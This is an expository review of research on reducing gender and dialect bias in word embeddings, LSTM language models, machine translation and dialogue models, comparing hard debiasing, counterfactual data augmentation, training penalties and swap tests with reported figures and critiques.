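Lu and colleagues also debiased a two-layer LSTM language model after training, when it could no longer relearn anything. The model had been trained on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured bias by comparing the log-probability of each occupation after "He is a" and after "She is a". Debiasing the embedding lowered the average difference by 72%, from 0.054 to 0.015, but raised perplexity from 83 to 1,128.

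Lu and colleagues explain that the later layers had adapted too closely to the old vectors. The damage is still surprising, because neutralizing a typical occupation in the Google News embedding barely moves its vector. Rescaling may be partly responsible, since the 2016 procedure sets every vector to length one, which would disturb a language model whose vectors vary in length. Lu and colleagues do not detail how they removed the gender component, so it is unclear whether they rescaled the vectors.

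The 72% drop in bias is hard to interpret. A badly damaged model may assign similar probabilities to an occupation after "he" and "she" because it predicts everything poorly. The original bias was also small, since a difference of 0.054 in log-probability means one probability is about 5.5% higher than the other.

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) worked much better in the same model. Swapping all gendered words in a copy of the training text lowered the bias by 85% and raised perplexity by only 0.24. A more careful version, which takes grammar into account and does not swap words such as "Queen" in "Queen Elizabeth", lowered the bias by 46% and raised perplexity by 0.64. The simpler version had an advantage in this test because it makes the same swap that the test sentences use.

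Editing vectors after training doesn't always ruin a generator. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, changed only the output vectors of GPT-2, Pythia, GPT-J and Llama-2. They replaced each vector u with

u + εWu,

where W is a matrix learned from labelled examples and ε sets the strength of the edit. With a matrix trained to avoid toxic language, the smallest GPT-2's probability of producing a toxic continuation fell from 0.52 to 0.13. The text became less fluent, as its perplexity under a larger model rose from 25 to 37.

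They did not test a gender projection, but their formula includes one. Setting εW to −ggᵀ subtracts the component along g from every output vector. The word scores are then the same as if g had been projected out of the last hidden state, because

h·(u − (u·g)g) = (h − (h·g)g)·u.

If the pronouns had been equalized first, "she" and "he" would be equally probable in every context, including after "My sister said that". Hard debiasing avoids this by not neutralizing the pronouns, but this also means that a hidden state that encodes a stereotype can make one pronoun more probable than the other.

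### A penalty during training

Penalizing gender components during training lets the network and its vectors adapt to each other. Bordia and Bowman (2019) did this in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* with three-layer LSTMs, which are tiny by current standards. They trained the models on Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and 1% of the sentences in a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles.

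At each training step they recomputed the bias subspace from pairs such as "man" and "woman", keeping enough directions to account for half of the variance. If the rows of N are the vectors of neutral words and the columns of B are these directions, the penalty is

λ ‖NB‖²,

the sum of the squared projections multiplied by a weight λ. The training procedure adds this penalty to the usual prediction error. Bordia and Bowman describe the method as the softer variant of the 2016 procedure. It has no equalize step, and it makes gender components costly without forcing them to zero.

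To see how the penalty affected the output, they generated about a million words from each model and computed a bias score for every neutral word. The score was the logarithm of the ratio between how often the word occurred within ten words of a female word and how often it occurred within ten words of a male word, adjusted for how common the female and male words were. They then fitted a line predicting a word's score in the generated text from its score in the training text. A slope of 1 would mean that the model reproduced the associations at full strength, and a slope of 0 that it did not reproduce them at all.

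| Training text | No penalty | Best weight | Weight 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.40 | 0.31 (λ = 0.01) | 0.38 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.29 | 0.20 (λ = 0.01) | 0.27 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.22 | 0.14 (λ = 0.5) | 0.21 |

A moderate penalty lowered the slope by 22% to 36%, and a heavy one undid almost all of that reduction. Perplexity stayed within about three points of the original in every case. These results are for models with only the input vectors penalized. When Bordia and Bowman penalized the input and output vectors together, perplexity rose far more than with either alone, though they do not say by how much. They acknowledge that the models with penalized input vectors could still learn bias in the output vectors or other parameters.

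The improvement appears in all three corpora, so it is unlikely to be pure chance, but the measurements are unstable. Bordia and Bowman repeated the analysis with a wider window in which distant words count for less. On Penn Treebank, the slope was 0.38 without a penalty, 0.36 at a penalty weight of 0.01, 0.24 at 0.1, 0.38 at 0.5 and −0.30 at 1.0. On the news articles, the average size of the bias scores rose from 0.43 to 0.85 at a weight of 0.1.

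Scores for single words fluctuate even more. In the WikiText-2 models, "manager" scored −1.60 without a penalty, where negative values mean male. At weights of 0.01, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, it scored −0.04, −1.08, −0.30 and −1.06. The paper gives one result for each weight and doesn't estimate how much results vary between training runs, so the weight with the best result may owe it partly to chance.

The published word lists also mistakenly put "wife" among the male words and "husband" among the female ones. This doesn't affect the bias subspace, which doesn't depend on the order of the words in a pair, but it would distort the bias scores if the researchers used the same lists to count neighbours.

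### Changing the output probabilities instead

Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, retested Bordia and Bowman's penalty against CDA and a method of their own. They used a two-layer LSTM that started from downloaded GloVe vectors, and trained it on about 8 million words from the Daily Mail. Their method leaves the vectors alone and penalizes unequal probabilities for the words of gendered pairs:

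L = (1/G) × Σ | log( P(female word) / P(male word) ) |, summed over G pairs.

For the pair "she" and "he", the term inside the bars is the log-odds derived above. The method therefore trains the network, at every position in the text, either to shrink the hidden state's component along the difference between the two words' output vectors or to make those vectors more alike.

The table gives their main results. Embedding bias measures how much occupations differ in their distance from the male and female words of each pair. Co-occurrence bias compares how often neutral words appear near male and female words in generated text, and the adjusted version corrects for how common the gendered words are. The next column covers the model's choice between words like "man" and "woman" after prompts such as "The doctor is a". Lower scores are better throughout.

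| Method | Embedding bias | Co-occurrence bias | Adjusted co-occurrence bias | Bias given an occupation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.528 | 0.531 | 0.282 | 1.447 | 117.8 |
| Projection penalty | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.329 | 1.861 | 114.4 |
| CDA | 0.268 | 0.208 | 0.149 | 0.703 | 118.0 |
| Equalizing loss (weight 1) | 0.002 | 0.218 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 121.0 |
| Equalizing loss (weight 0.5) with CDA | 0.000 | 0.205 | 0.145 | 0.000 | 118.0 |

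The projection penalty lowered embedding bias by 29%, as intended, and slightly improved perplexity. But bias after an occupation prompt rose from 1.447 to 1.861. These figures are average absolute log ratios, so the typical ratio between the probabilities of the two gendered words in a pair rose from about 4 to 1 to more than 6 to 1. In the reverse test, which measures the probability of each occupation after a gendered word, bias rose by 11%.

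The penalty lowered co-occurrence bias from 0.531 to 0.381, but it seems to have made the model mention women more often without weakening the link between particular words and gender. The generated text contained 1.4 male words for every female word without the penalty, and almost equal numbers with it. A neutral word therefore became more likely to appear near female words, whatever its meaning. The adjusted score, which corrects for this, rose from 0.282 to 0.329.

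This doesn't flatly contradict Bordia and Bowman, who used a different model and measured a slope. Qian and colleagues tuned the weight of the penalty before comparing it, so the comparison was fair. But the retest shows that bias in the embedding and bias in the output can move in opposite directions within one model. This is possible because the log-odds depend on the hidden state as well as on the vectors.

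CDA improved every measure of bias with almost no increase in perplexity. The equalizing loss did slightly worse on co-occurrence but reduced the occupation bias to zero. That zero is nearly automatic, since the loss penalizes the same quantity that the test measures. It may not be desirable either, because the loss applies in every context and so also pushes the model towards equal probabilities for "she" and "he" after "My sister said that". Qian and colleagues suggest a version that takes context into account as future work.

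Perplexity would rise only slightly if the model lost the ability to match pronouns to people. Suppose that 4% of the words in a text are gendered, and that a model that always predicted the right gender now splits its probability evenly between the two words of each pair. Its perplexity would rise by only 2.8%, from 118 to about 121. The measured increase was about the same size. This doesn't prove that the model lost the ability, but ruling it out would require a test on ordinary sentences about mothers and brothers.

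### Hard-debiased vectors in machine translation

Escudé Font and Costa-jussà (2019) tested the full 2016 procedure directly in machine translation, in *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques*. They trained English-to-Spanish translation programs on 16.6 million sentence pairs. Each program had an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation one word at a time. The researchers hard-debiased GloVe vectors with Bolukbasi and colleagues' code, translating the word lists for the Spanish side, and loaded the vectors into the encoder, the decoder or both. Training then updated the vectors further.

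The test sentences follow the pattern "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as an accounting clerk". The Spanish translation of "friend" should be "amiga" if the sentence mentions "her" or "Mary" and "amigo" if it mentions "him" or "John". The programs almost always got the male versions right. The table shows how often they wrote "amiga" when they should have. It also gives their BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how closely ordinary translations match human ones.

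| Starting vectors | Loaded into | "her" | "Mary" | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 99.8% | 69.5% | 29.78 |
| GloVe | encoder | 2.6% | 0.0% | 30.21 |
| GloVe | decoder | 95.0% | 4.0% | 30.24 |
| GloVe | both | 100.0% | 90.0% | 30.62 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | encoder | 100.0% | 99.5% | 30.16 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | decoder | 12.0% | 0.0% | 30.09 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | both | 99.9% | 100.0% | 29.95 |

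Escudé Font and Costa-jussà emphasize the last row, where accuracy for "Mary" is 30 points higher than with random starting vectors and 10 points higher than with ordinary GloVe. Translation quality was no worse than with random vectors, but it was 0.67 BLEU points lower than with ordinary GloVe in both places.

The other rows make it difficult to credit debiasing for the improvement. Hard-debiased vectors in the decoder alone gave 12% for "her" sentences, which the program with random vectors already translated almost perfectly. Ordinary GloVe vectors in the encoder alone gave 2.6%. The algebra of hard debiasing does not predict such swings. All the test sentences share one pattern, so a program that learns a slightly different rule for "friend" can get nearly all of them right or nearly all wrong. Several training runs for each row would show how much of the variation is due to chance,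 but the paper gives only one set of results.

The translation of the occupation is more relevant to stereotypes, and the published example is less favourable on this point. The programs with hard-debiased vectors all translated a female refrigeration mechanic's occupation as the masculine "mecánico". The feminine "mecánica" appeared only when GN-GloVe, the embedding that confines gender to one number during training, was loaded into both encoder and decoder.

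*Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) tested hard debiasing in a translation program that had already finished training, so further training could not undo the edit. The program translated 1,584 English sentences into German, Hebrew and Russian. Each sentence was about a person whose gender doesn't match the stereotype of their job, such as a female doctor. The score is the percentage of translations that keep the person's gender. Editing the encoder's input vectors raised the average score from 48.1% to 49.6%. Editing the decoder's input or output vectors gave an average of 48.0%.

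The paper attributes this difference to a non-linear step in hard debiasing, but subtracting a projection on a fixed direction is linear. Another possible reason is that whether the decoder produces the masculine "Arzt" or the feminine "Ärztin" also depends on coordinates that the edit does not change. LEACE, a newer method that prevents any linear classifier from detecting gender, raised the score to 53.8% at the decoder.

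The choice of which tokens to edit also mattered. When the researchers edited every token in the vocabulary, the translations became garbled, much as the language model's perplexity rose sharply in Lu and colleagues' experiment. Editing only occupation words avoided this. It worked best for words stored as a single token, presumably because the pieces of a longer word also appear in unrelated words. Only 59% of the Russian occupation words were single tokens, compared with 83% of the German ones, and Russian translations hardly improved under any of the methods.

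People also checked the Hebrew translations made with edited encoder vectors. The edit changed 184 of the 1,584 sentences. It corrected the person's gender in 32% of these and introduced an error in 3%, for a net gain of about 53 sentences, or 3% of the test set.

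## What happens in dialogue models

No published study seems to have loaded hard-debiased vectors unchanged into a dialogue model and measured its replies. The closest experiment used ordinary text instead of conversations. In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2017), Henderson, Sinha and colleagues trained two LSTM language models on a one-billion-word benchmark, one with the original word2vec vectors and one with Bolukbasi and colleagues' debiased version. They gave each model 50 male-stereotyped and 50 female-stereotyped occupations as opening words, generated 1,000 continuations for each, and counted the gendered words.

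With the debiased vectors, the male share of gendered words fell from 75.45% to 74.37% after male-stereotyped occupations and from 71.51% to 69.59% after female-stereotyped ones. A few occupations changed much more, such as "the evangelist", where the male share fell from about 83% to 71%.

Henderson and colleagues describe the overall change as a shift of about 1–2.5% towards an even distribution. The debiased vectors made the model mention women a little more often in general, but did not weaken the link between occupation and gender. A model without occupational stereotypes would produce the same male share after both groups of occupations, but the gap between the groups grew slightly, from 3.9 to 4.8 points. With only one model of each kind, that increase is small enough to be chance. The main text does not specify whether training also updated the vectors, which would have given the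 model a second way to relearn the bias.

Other researchers have used hard-debiased vectors to score a generator's output. Yeo and Chen (2020), in *Defining and Evaluating Fair Natural Language Generation*, had the language model GPT-2 complete prompts such as "She works as" and "He works as". They scored each occupation in the output by its projection on the gender direction of word2vec. The average was 0.096 after female prompts and 0.009 after male ones. With hard-debiased word2vec, the averages were 0.040 and 0.018, so the gap was three quarters smaller. Only the scoring vectors had changed, so the smaller gap does not reflect any change in GPT-2. Neutralized occupations always score zero, so the remaining nonzero averages must come from words that are exempt because they are gendered by definition, such as "congresswoman".

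### A swap test for replies

The best-known study of gender bias in dialogue models changes the gendered words in a message and compares the replies. Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2019), in *Does Gender Matter?*, collected Twitter messages that contained words such as "he", "dad" or "husband" and made a copy of each with the opposite word. If D is the dialogue model and M a measure of its replies, they call the model fair when

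average of M(D(C_male)) = average of M(D(C_female)),

where C_male and C_female are the two versions of a message. They used 300,000 such pairs for each model.

Their main model was a sequence-to-sequence network, in which one LSTM reads the message and another writes the reply. It started from GloVe vectors and learned from about 2.5 million Twitter exchanges. One program classified each reply as offensive or not, and another identified strongly positive and negative replies. The researchers also counted words about careers and family.

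The model gave offensive replies to 36.8% of the male messages and 40.1% of the female ones. Strongly negative replies were also more common for female messages (1.15% against 0.71%), as were family words (0.0351 per reply against 0.0216). The difference in career words was not statistically significant. A second model, which picked its reply from 500,000 stored tweets, gave offensive replies to 21.1% of male messages and 23.8% of female ones. Liu and colleagues point out that developers of this type of model can simply delete biased replies from the store.

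With 300,000 pairs, a difference of a quarter of a percentage point in offensive replies is statistically significant, so the size of each gap matters more than its p-value. The main model's gap of 3.3 points is well above that threshold. Some of that gap may come from the classifier, if it rates sentences about women as more offensive than the same sentences about men.

Liu and colleagues conclude that dialogue systems are less friendly to women, but their test measures how a model responds to messages about women, which may differ from how it responds to women who use it. The swapped words usually refer to the person under discussion, not to the user. For example, someone who writes that "she has a really cute laugh" could be of any gender.

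### Merging "he" with "she"

To reduce these differences, Liu and colleagues added a penalty on word vectors to the training loss:

L = L_original + k Σ |e_w − e_w′|, summed over all gendered pairs,

where e_w and e_w′ are the vectors of two paired words, the bars stand for length, and k is 0.5. The penalty pulls "he" and "she" together, along with every other pair on the list. Its gradient for e_w is k(e_w − e_w′)/|e_w − e_w′|, which has length k no matter how close the vectors already are. A penalty on the squared distance would weaken as the gap closed. This one keeps pulling at full strength, so the vectors end up almost identical unless the prediction loss pushes them apart more strongly.

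The table compares the model trained with this penalty with the original and with one trained using CDA.

| Measure | Original, male | Original, female | Penalty, both | CDA, male | CDA, female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies | 36.8% | 40.1% | 22.98% | 35.8% | 37.3% |
| Strongly positive replies | 2.62% | 2.53% | 1.82% | 1.89% | 1.70% |
| Strongly negative replies | 0.71% | 1.15% | 0.08% | 0.64% | 0.63% |
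| Family words per reply | 0.0216 | 0.0351 | 0.0014 | 0.0027 | 0.0029 |
| Career words per reply | 0.0034 | 0.0030 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

With the penalty, every difference between the replies to male and female messages is zero. This follows from the method, because if "he" and "she" have the same input vector, the network receives the same numbers for both versions of a message. It then computes the same hidden states and, unless it picks words at random, writes the same reply. D(C_male) therefore equals D(C_female), and the difference is zero under any measure M. Yeo and Chen note a similar problem with their own definition of fairness, under which a program that produces the same sentence for every prompt is perfectly fair.

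Hard debiasing edits neutral words and keeps "she" and "he" apart, at (0.714, 0.7, 0) and (−0.714, 0.7, 0) in the made-up embedding, so the network can still distinguish the two messages and may answer them differently. The penalty instead gives the two pronouns the same vector and does not act on "nurse". This makes every word equally close to "he" and "she", which hard debiasing ensures for neutral words without merging the pronouns. The result in the table is therefore not evidence about hard debiasing.

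The swap test also cannot show what the merged model has learned about other words. Suppose the model gives more dismissive replies to messages about nurses than to messages about engineers, because the people in its training data did so. Swapping "he" and "she" leaves "nurse" and "engineer" unchanged, so both versions of the nurse message get the same dismissive reply and the model passes the test.

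Liu and colleagues warn that the penalty makes replies to the two genders similar and may reduce their diversity. Judging by the word counts, replies seem to have become more generic with both methods. Family words became at least 15 times rarer with the penalty and at least eight times rarer with CDA, and career words almost disappeared. When family words are this rare, the gender difference in how often they appear will also be small.

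CDA enlarged the training set from 2.6 to 4.2 million exchanges and cut the gap in offensive replies from 3.3 to 1.5 points. The paper's summary describes the remaining differences as no longer significant, but by its own figures the differences in offensive and positive replies were still significant with CDA. The relative gap in positive replies widened from 3.4% to 10.1%. Still, a model trained with CDA receives different vectors for "he" and "she", so a small gap is better evidence that it learned to reply even-handedly than the zero gaps produced by merging.

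The race experiment used the same design with word pairs such as "this" and "dis", or "the" and "da". These pairs compare standard English with African American English, so the experiment tests how the model responds to dialect more than to race. The original model gave offensive replies to 26.1% of the standard English versions and 27.1% of the African American English versions. The gap in unpleasant words was much larger, with 0.081 per reply for standard English and 0.134 for African American English. After training with the penalty, the offence rate was 18.0% for both, and unpleasant words fell to 0.0046 and 0.0047 per reply. With CDA, the offence rates were 23.7% and 23.6%, with about 0.05 unpleasant words per reply for both. The remaining differences were not significant with either method.

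Merging is easier to defend for these pairs. "This" and "dis" mean the same thing, so merging them removes only information about style, while merging "he" and "she" removes information about whom a message refers to. The race differences are not exactly zero, perhaps because some pairs match a phrase with a single word, such as "very good" with "supafly". Merging word vectors cannot make messages of different lengths identical.

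### Separating stereotypes from ordinary gender cues

In a follow-up study, *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning* (2020), Liu, Wang and colleagues tried to remove stereotypes while keeping the information that a message is about a man or a woman. Their method, Debiased-Chat, distinguishes legitimate gender features, such as "she" or "actress", from biased ones, such as calling a woman "jealous" where the model would have praised a man.

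To get examples of legitimate gender features, the researchers collected sentences that mention only one gender and discarded any that were offensive or strongly emotional or that contained career or family words. This left about 288,000 sentences from Twitter and 58,000 from a Reddit forum on films. They then trained a network to compress each sentence into two lists of numbers from which it could reconstruct the sentence. A classifier should be able to tell the gender from the first list but not from the second, which should hold the rest of the content.

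While the dialogue model is being trained, the trained network splits each generated reply into the same two lists, and two classifiers, one for each list, predict whether the original message was about a man or a woman. Training rewards the dialogue model if the classifier given the legitimate features predicts correctly and the one given the remaining content is uncertain. A reply may therefore contain "she", but if the model uses "jealous" more often for women than for men, the second classifier can predict the gender from the content. To make that classifier uncertain, training has to maximize the entropy −Σ p log p of its predicted probabilities, which is highest at 50:50. The published formula minimizes it, presumably because of a sign error, since the text describes the intended effect correctly.

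The separation was incomplete. On Twitter sentences, a classifier identified gender with 97.1% accuracy from the gender features and still reached 68.0% from the remaining content. The second figure is 18 points above an even chance, so substantial gender information remained, though the paper calls the result slightly better than guessing. On Reddit, accuracy from the remaining content was 60.0%.

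The researchers compared their model with CDA and the merging penalty, this time with k at 0.25 and 30,000 pairs of messages from each site. Diversity here is the number of distinct two-word sequences as a percentage of all generated words.

| Method | Offensive, Twitter (male / female) | Offensive, Reddit (male / female) | Diversity, Twitter | Diversity, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% / 22.3% | 21.3% / 27.3% | 2.90 | 0.51 |
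| CDA | 30.8% / 32.1% | 38.3% / 52.9% | 1.28 | 0.30 |
| Merging penalty | 24.1% / 24.1% | 48.1% / 48.1% | 1.91 | 0.83 |
| Debiased-Chat | 12.8% / 13.3% | 17.4% / 17.8% | 3.46 | 0.92 |

The merging penalty again produced nearly identical replies for both genders, but on Reddit almost half of them were offensive, about twice as many as before. Merging therefore does not reliably reduce offensive replies, although the rate was lower in the first study. Even the unedited Twitter models, which had similar designs and training data, gave about 37–40% offensive replies in the first study and 17–22% in the second.

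CDA did worse than in the first study, and on Reddit it widened the gap in offensive replies from 6 to 14.6 points. Merging reduced diversity on Twitter, as feared, but increased it on Reddit. The diversity measure doesn't show whether a model gives the same reply to both versions of a message. In one published example, the merged model gave the same reply to messages about a sick boy and a sick girl, calling both "she".

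Debiased-Chat has the best figures in the table, and it also narrowed the gaps between replies to male and female messages on the other measures. Family words on Twitter went from 0.032 and 0.150 per reply to 0.0035 and 0.0038. The difference in positive replies on Twitter remained significant, with 3.3% of replies to male messages being positive and 2.9% of replies to female ones. Part of this success is expected, because training continued until the model passed the same kind of swap test on a separate set of messages.

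Which gender features count as legitimate also depends on the filter. Debiased-Chat answered the message about the sick boy with "He is a very handsome man", and it twice called the sick girl a beautiful woman. Liu, Wang and colleagues present these replies as a success because they contain distinct gender features. But they are odd responses to an illness, and praising looks in gendered terms is arguably a stereotype that the filter let through.

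### Hard debiasing as a training loss

The closest relative of hard debiasing in an actual dialogue model is a training loss for DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 that learned from 147 million Reddit exchanges. Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021), in *REDDITBIAS*, used the smallest version, with 117 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They took the output vectors of paired group words, such as "muslim" and "christian", halved their differences, and kept enough principal directions b₁, …, b_k to explain half of the variance. Whenever a stereotyped word such as "dangerous" appeared in the training text, they added the loss

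L_HD = Σ |b_j (h·b_j)|, summed over the k directions,

where h is the hidden state at that word. Each term is the length of h's projection on one direction. The loss resembles Bordia and Bowman's penalty but acts on hidden states instead of entries in the embedding table. It has no equalize step, and it discourages a group component without subtracting it.

The log-odds of "muslim" over "christian" as the next word are h·(u_muslim − u_christian). If the loss removes the hidden state's component along that difference at "dangerous", the two words become equally probable immediately after "dangerous". But in a sentence such as "Muslims are dangerous", the group comes first, and the probability of "dangerous" depends on the hidden state at "are", which the loss does not penalize. The loss can affect such sentences only indirectly, through weights that the network uses at every position.

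Barikeri and colleagues built their test from Reddit comments that link a minority group with a negative stereotype. Three annotators marked which comments expressed a bias. The researchers then made a second version of each biased phrase by replacing the minority group with the dominant one, for instance "jews" with "christians". Each type of bias had between 235 and 254 test phrases. After removing outliers, the researchers used a t-test to compare the model's perplexity on the two versions. A negative t-value means that the stereotyped version is more predictable to the model.

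Before debiasing, DialoGPT showed a significant bias against Jews and against Muslims. The differences for gender, race and sexual orientation were not significant, and only the gender difference was in the stereotypical direction. Barikeri and colleagues suggest that DialoGPT's developers had already removed much of the relevant language when they filtered offensive phrases out of its training data. Because DialoGPT had no significant gender bias to begin with, the experiment can't show whether the loss removes gender bias.

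The hard-debiasing loss and CDA both made the two religious biases statistically insignificant. Two other losses did so for only one religion each. One, adapted from Qian and colleagues, equalizes the probabilities of paired words, and the other equalizes their distance to stereotyped words. Bias could remain despite an insignificant result on a couple of hundred phrases. Perplexity also depends on how common the group words are, and the test has no neutral sentences to separate this effect from that of the stereotype.

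For gender, race and orientation, all four methods tended to reverse the stereotype, in a few cases significantly. The models came to associate "nurse" with "father" and "criminal" with "caucasian". The hard-debiasing loss is lowest when the projection is zero, so a reversal does not minimize it. The reversal presumably arises because the test measures the model in a different place from where the loss constrains it. Barikeri and colleagues conclude that developers should measure bias before and after debiasing.

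They also checked whether the models could still perform useful tasks. One task was to track what a user has asked for, such as a restaurant's area and price range. The table shows the F-scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Jews / Christians | Muslims / Christians | Race | Gender | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .9444 | .9444 | .9444 | .9444 | .9444 |
| Hard-debiasing loss | .9417 | .8813 | .9438 | .9404 | .9469 |
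| CDA | .9460 | .9481 | .9462 | .9464 | .9459 |
| Equal probabilities | .9402 | .9446 | .6870 | .9411 | .9428 |
| Equal distances | .9455 | .9459 | .9105 | .6880 | .9461 |

The paper concludes that hard debiasing preserves the model's conversational abilities. The table supports this for four of the five types of bias, but the score fell from .9444 to .8813 for Muslims and Christians, one of only two settings with significant bias to remove. The paper notes the two drops to about .69 as exceptions, but not this one. Since each figure seems to come from a single run, the drop may be due to chance in training. On a second task, writing replies, the hard-debiased models scored about the same as the original. CDA removed the same religious biases without any comparable loss.

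In this experiment, CDA further trained DialoGPT on hostile comments about Muslims and on copies rewritten to be about Christians. This can balance the two groups, but it also gives the model more training in writing hostile sentences about both.

### Changing the conversations instead of the vectors

In *Queens are Powerful too*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019) decided against projection. They knew of one attempt to extend Bolukbasi and colleagues' method from words to sentences, but they rejected this approach because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that the original method hides bias in embeddings without removing it. They did not test projection in a dialogue model, so their decision is not additional evidence against it.

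LIGHT is a collection of conversations that crowd workers wrote for a fantasy adventure game. It has 258 male and 159 female characters, and 73.4% of the gendered words in its dialogues are male. One character description is of a wife who spends her days cooking and cleaning for her husband. A Transformer trained on LIGHT exaggerated the imbalance. Even when the only gendered words in the human reply were female, 78% of the model's gendered words were male. In one conversation, it generated a line introducing its character as Abigail, "the king of this kingdom".

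Dinan and colleagues tried three remedies, the first of which was counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). For the second, crowd workers wrote new characters and 507 new conversations, with instructions to assume that men and women are equals. Although asked for strong and diverse characters, the workers invented three times as many men as women, and the researchers left out those male characters. For the third, the researchers appended a control token to the input of each training example to show whether the reply contains male words, female words, both or neither. After training, a developer can choose the token to influence which words the model uses.

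When the human reply contained female words but no male ones, CDA lowered the male share from 78% to 56%, the new conversations to 72%, and the control tokens to 3%. Combining all three lowered it to 7%. But the models with control tokens had an advantage because the test gave them the marker that matched the human reply, which in effect specified the gender to mention. A deployed chatbot has no human reply to take the marker from, so someone has to choose one.

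When the model combining all three remedies was set to use no gendered words, only about 0.2% of the words it generated were gendered, compared with 2.4% or more before. Its replies overlapped slightly more with the human replies than the original model's did. Human judges found it harder to guess the speaker's gender but considered the conversations equally engaging. In a separate test with matching markers, 10.37% of the combined model's replies were offensive, compared with 14.25% of the original model's and 13.0% of the human replies.

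These results are good evidence that developers can control how often a model mentions men and women, but weaker evidence about stereotypes. As Liu and colleagues object, counting gendered words does not separate bias from reasonable differences between genders. A reply can also be demeaning without using any word on the list, and Dinan and colleagues' lists lack "hag" and "wench", which are common in LIGHT.

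### Stereotypes without a matching word

Some stereotypes involve words that have no opposite-gender counterpart to swap in. For example, a chatbot might bring up shopping more often with women, but "shopping" has no male equivalent. Smith and Williams (2021), in *Hi, my name is Martha*, therefore compared whole conversations. Two copies of BlenderBot, a dialogue model with 2.7 billion parameters, talked to each other for 12 turns, and one introduced itself at the start with a man's or a woman's name. Over about a million conversations, women's names led to more use of "fashion", "mall" and "romance", and men's names to more use of "finance", "poker" and "engineering".

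Replies also differed with the race associated with a name. Of the first replies that contained the phrase "real name", 96% were responses to a name common among Black Americans. A test based on a list of word pairs such as "he" and "she" would not have detected this.

As an overall measure, Smith and Williams had a classifier guess the gender of the name from the conversation. It was right 1.40 percentage points more often than chance, which is a small difference but could matter over many conversations. They then trained BlenderBot further on its own conversations with the names shuffled, which lowered the figure to 0.15. When the speaker opened with a description such as "I am an elderly woman" instead of a name, the same training lowered it only from 2.92 to 2.32. Further training without shuffled names lowered it to 2.47, so the shuffling itself had very little effect. Penalizing words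 typical of one gender's conversations worked better on descriptions, lowering the figure to 1.26.

Like the merging penalty, shuffling mainly fixed the difference it targeted. A test using names alone would have shown almost complete success. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a 2024 study, acknowledges a related limitation. It varies the user's name but keeps the message the same, so it misses differences in how groups write and what they write about. If women ask different questions from men, a chatbot could serve them worse without reacting to their names.

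### Tests of conversational models in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have tested newer models without applying hard debiasing, and their results suggest that testing a single reply can miss bias. *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (2025) examined cases in which voice models first gave the same negative answer to every group of speakers. When the researchers challenged that answer for up to four more turns, the models changed it more readily for some groups than for others. GLM-4-Voice showed larger differences by gender, and Qwen2.5 by age.

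*DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in longer conversations. GPT-4o-mini started from 240 stereotypes about gender, race, religion and other characteristics, and wrote each of the user's later messages in response to the tested model's last answer. It also judged whether each reply endorsed or reinforced the stereotype. Some conversations had their first biased reply only after the fifth turn, and in others bias disappeared and came back, but biased replies did not become steadily more common from turn to turn. All six models gave fewer biased replies when asked about a stereotype only once.

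In BlenderBot, by contrast, gender differences were largest right after the introduction and then faded. The two findings are compatible, since a name at the start becomes less relevant as a conversation moves on, while Hida and colleagues' simulated user keeps returning to the stereotype. Their figures show the bias such a user can elicit and don't estimate how often bias occurs in ordinary use. The judge agreed moderately well with human raters, who were three of the paper's authors.

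The form of the question matters at least as much as the number of turns. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tests ten models with 14 to 120 billion parameters on sentences from RedditBias and other collections. In one version, a model judged a stereotyped sentence and its opposite in separate prompts. In the other, it was given both and had to choose one. The score is the difference between how often the model favours each option, so 0 means no preference and 1 means it always favours the stereotype.

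On the gender sentences from RedditBias, the absolute scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.16 with separate prompts and from 0.51 to 0.82 with a forced choice. A score of 0.82 means that the model picked the stereotypical answer 91% of the time. Swap tests also present the two versions separately, so a model can do well on them and still consistently pick one version over the other in a forced choice.

A forced choice exaggerates in the other direction, because a model that follows a preference every time gets a high score, however weak the preference is. On RedditBias the models also judged which association was more unusual, and calling a male nurse more unusual than a female one may be accurate. In other tests, most of the models chose women when asked who should receive an advantage, and the models attributed toxic statements overwhelmingly to men. When the prompt contained enough information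 to answer the question, the difference between the two formats was no longer significant.

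## Whether embedding scores predict bias in a system's output

A developer can check a hard-debiased embedding in seconds by computing its WEAT score or the average projection of its occupation words on the gender direction. Researchers call these scores "intrinsic" because they depend only on the word vectors. "Extrinsic" measures assess the output of a finished system, such as how often it translates a female doctor as a man.

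Hard debiasing changes only word vectors, but its users want fairer systems, so they need embedding scores to predict bias in the output. Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote that debiased embeddings can be used in applications "without amplifying gender bias", but they tested only the vectors. One counterexample is Qian and colleagues' language model, in which a penalty lowered embedding bias but raised output bias after occupation prompts.

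### Correlations across hundreds of systems

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) knew of no study confirming that embedding scores predict a system's bias, so they tested this in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors, made versions with more and less bias, and computed WEAT scores for each. They then trained a system on each version, keeping the vectors frozen so that training could not undo the edits, and measured the system's bias. In all, they trained hundreds of models.

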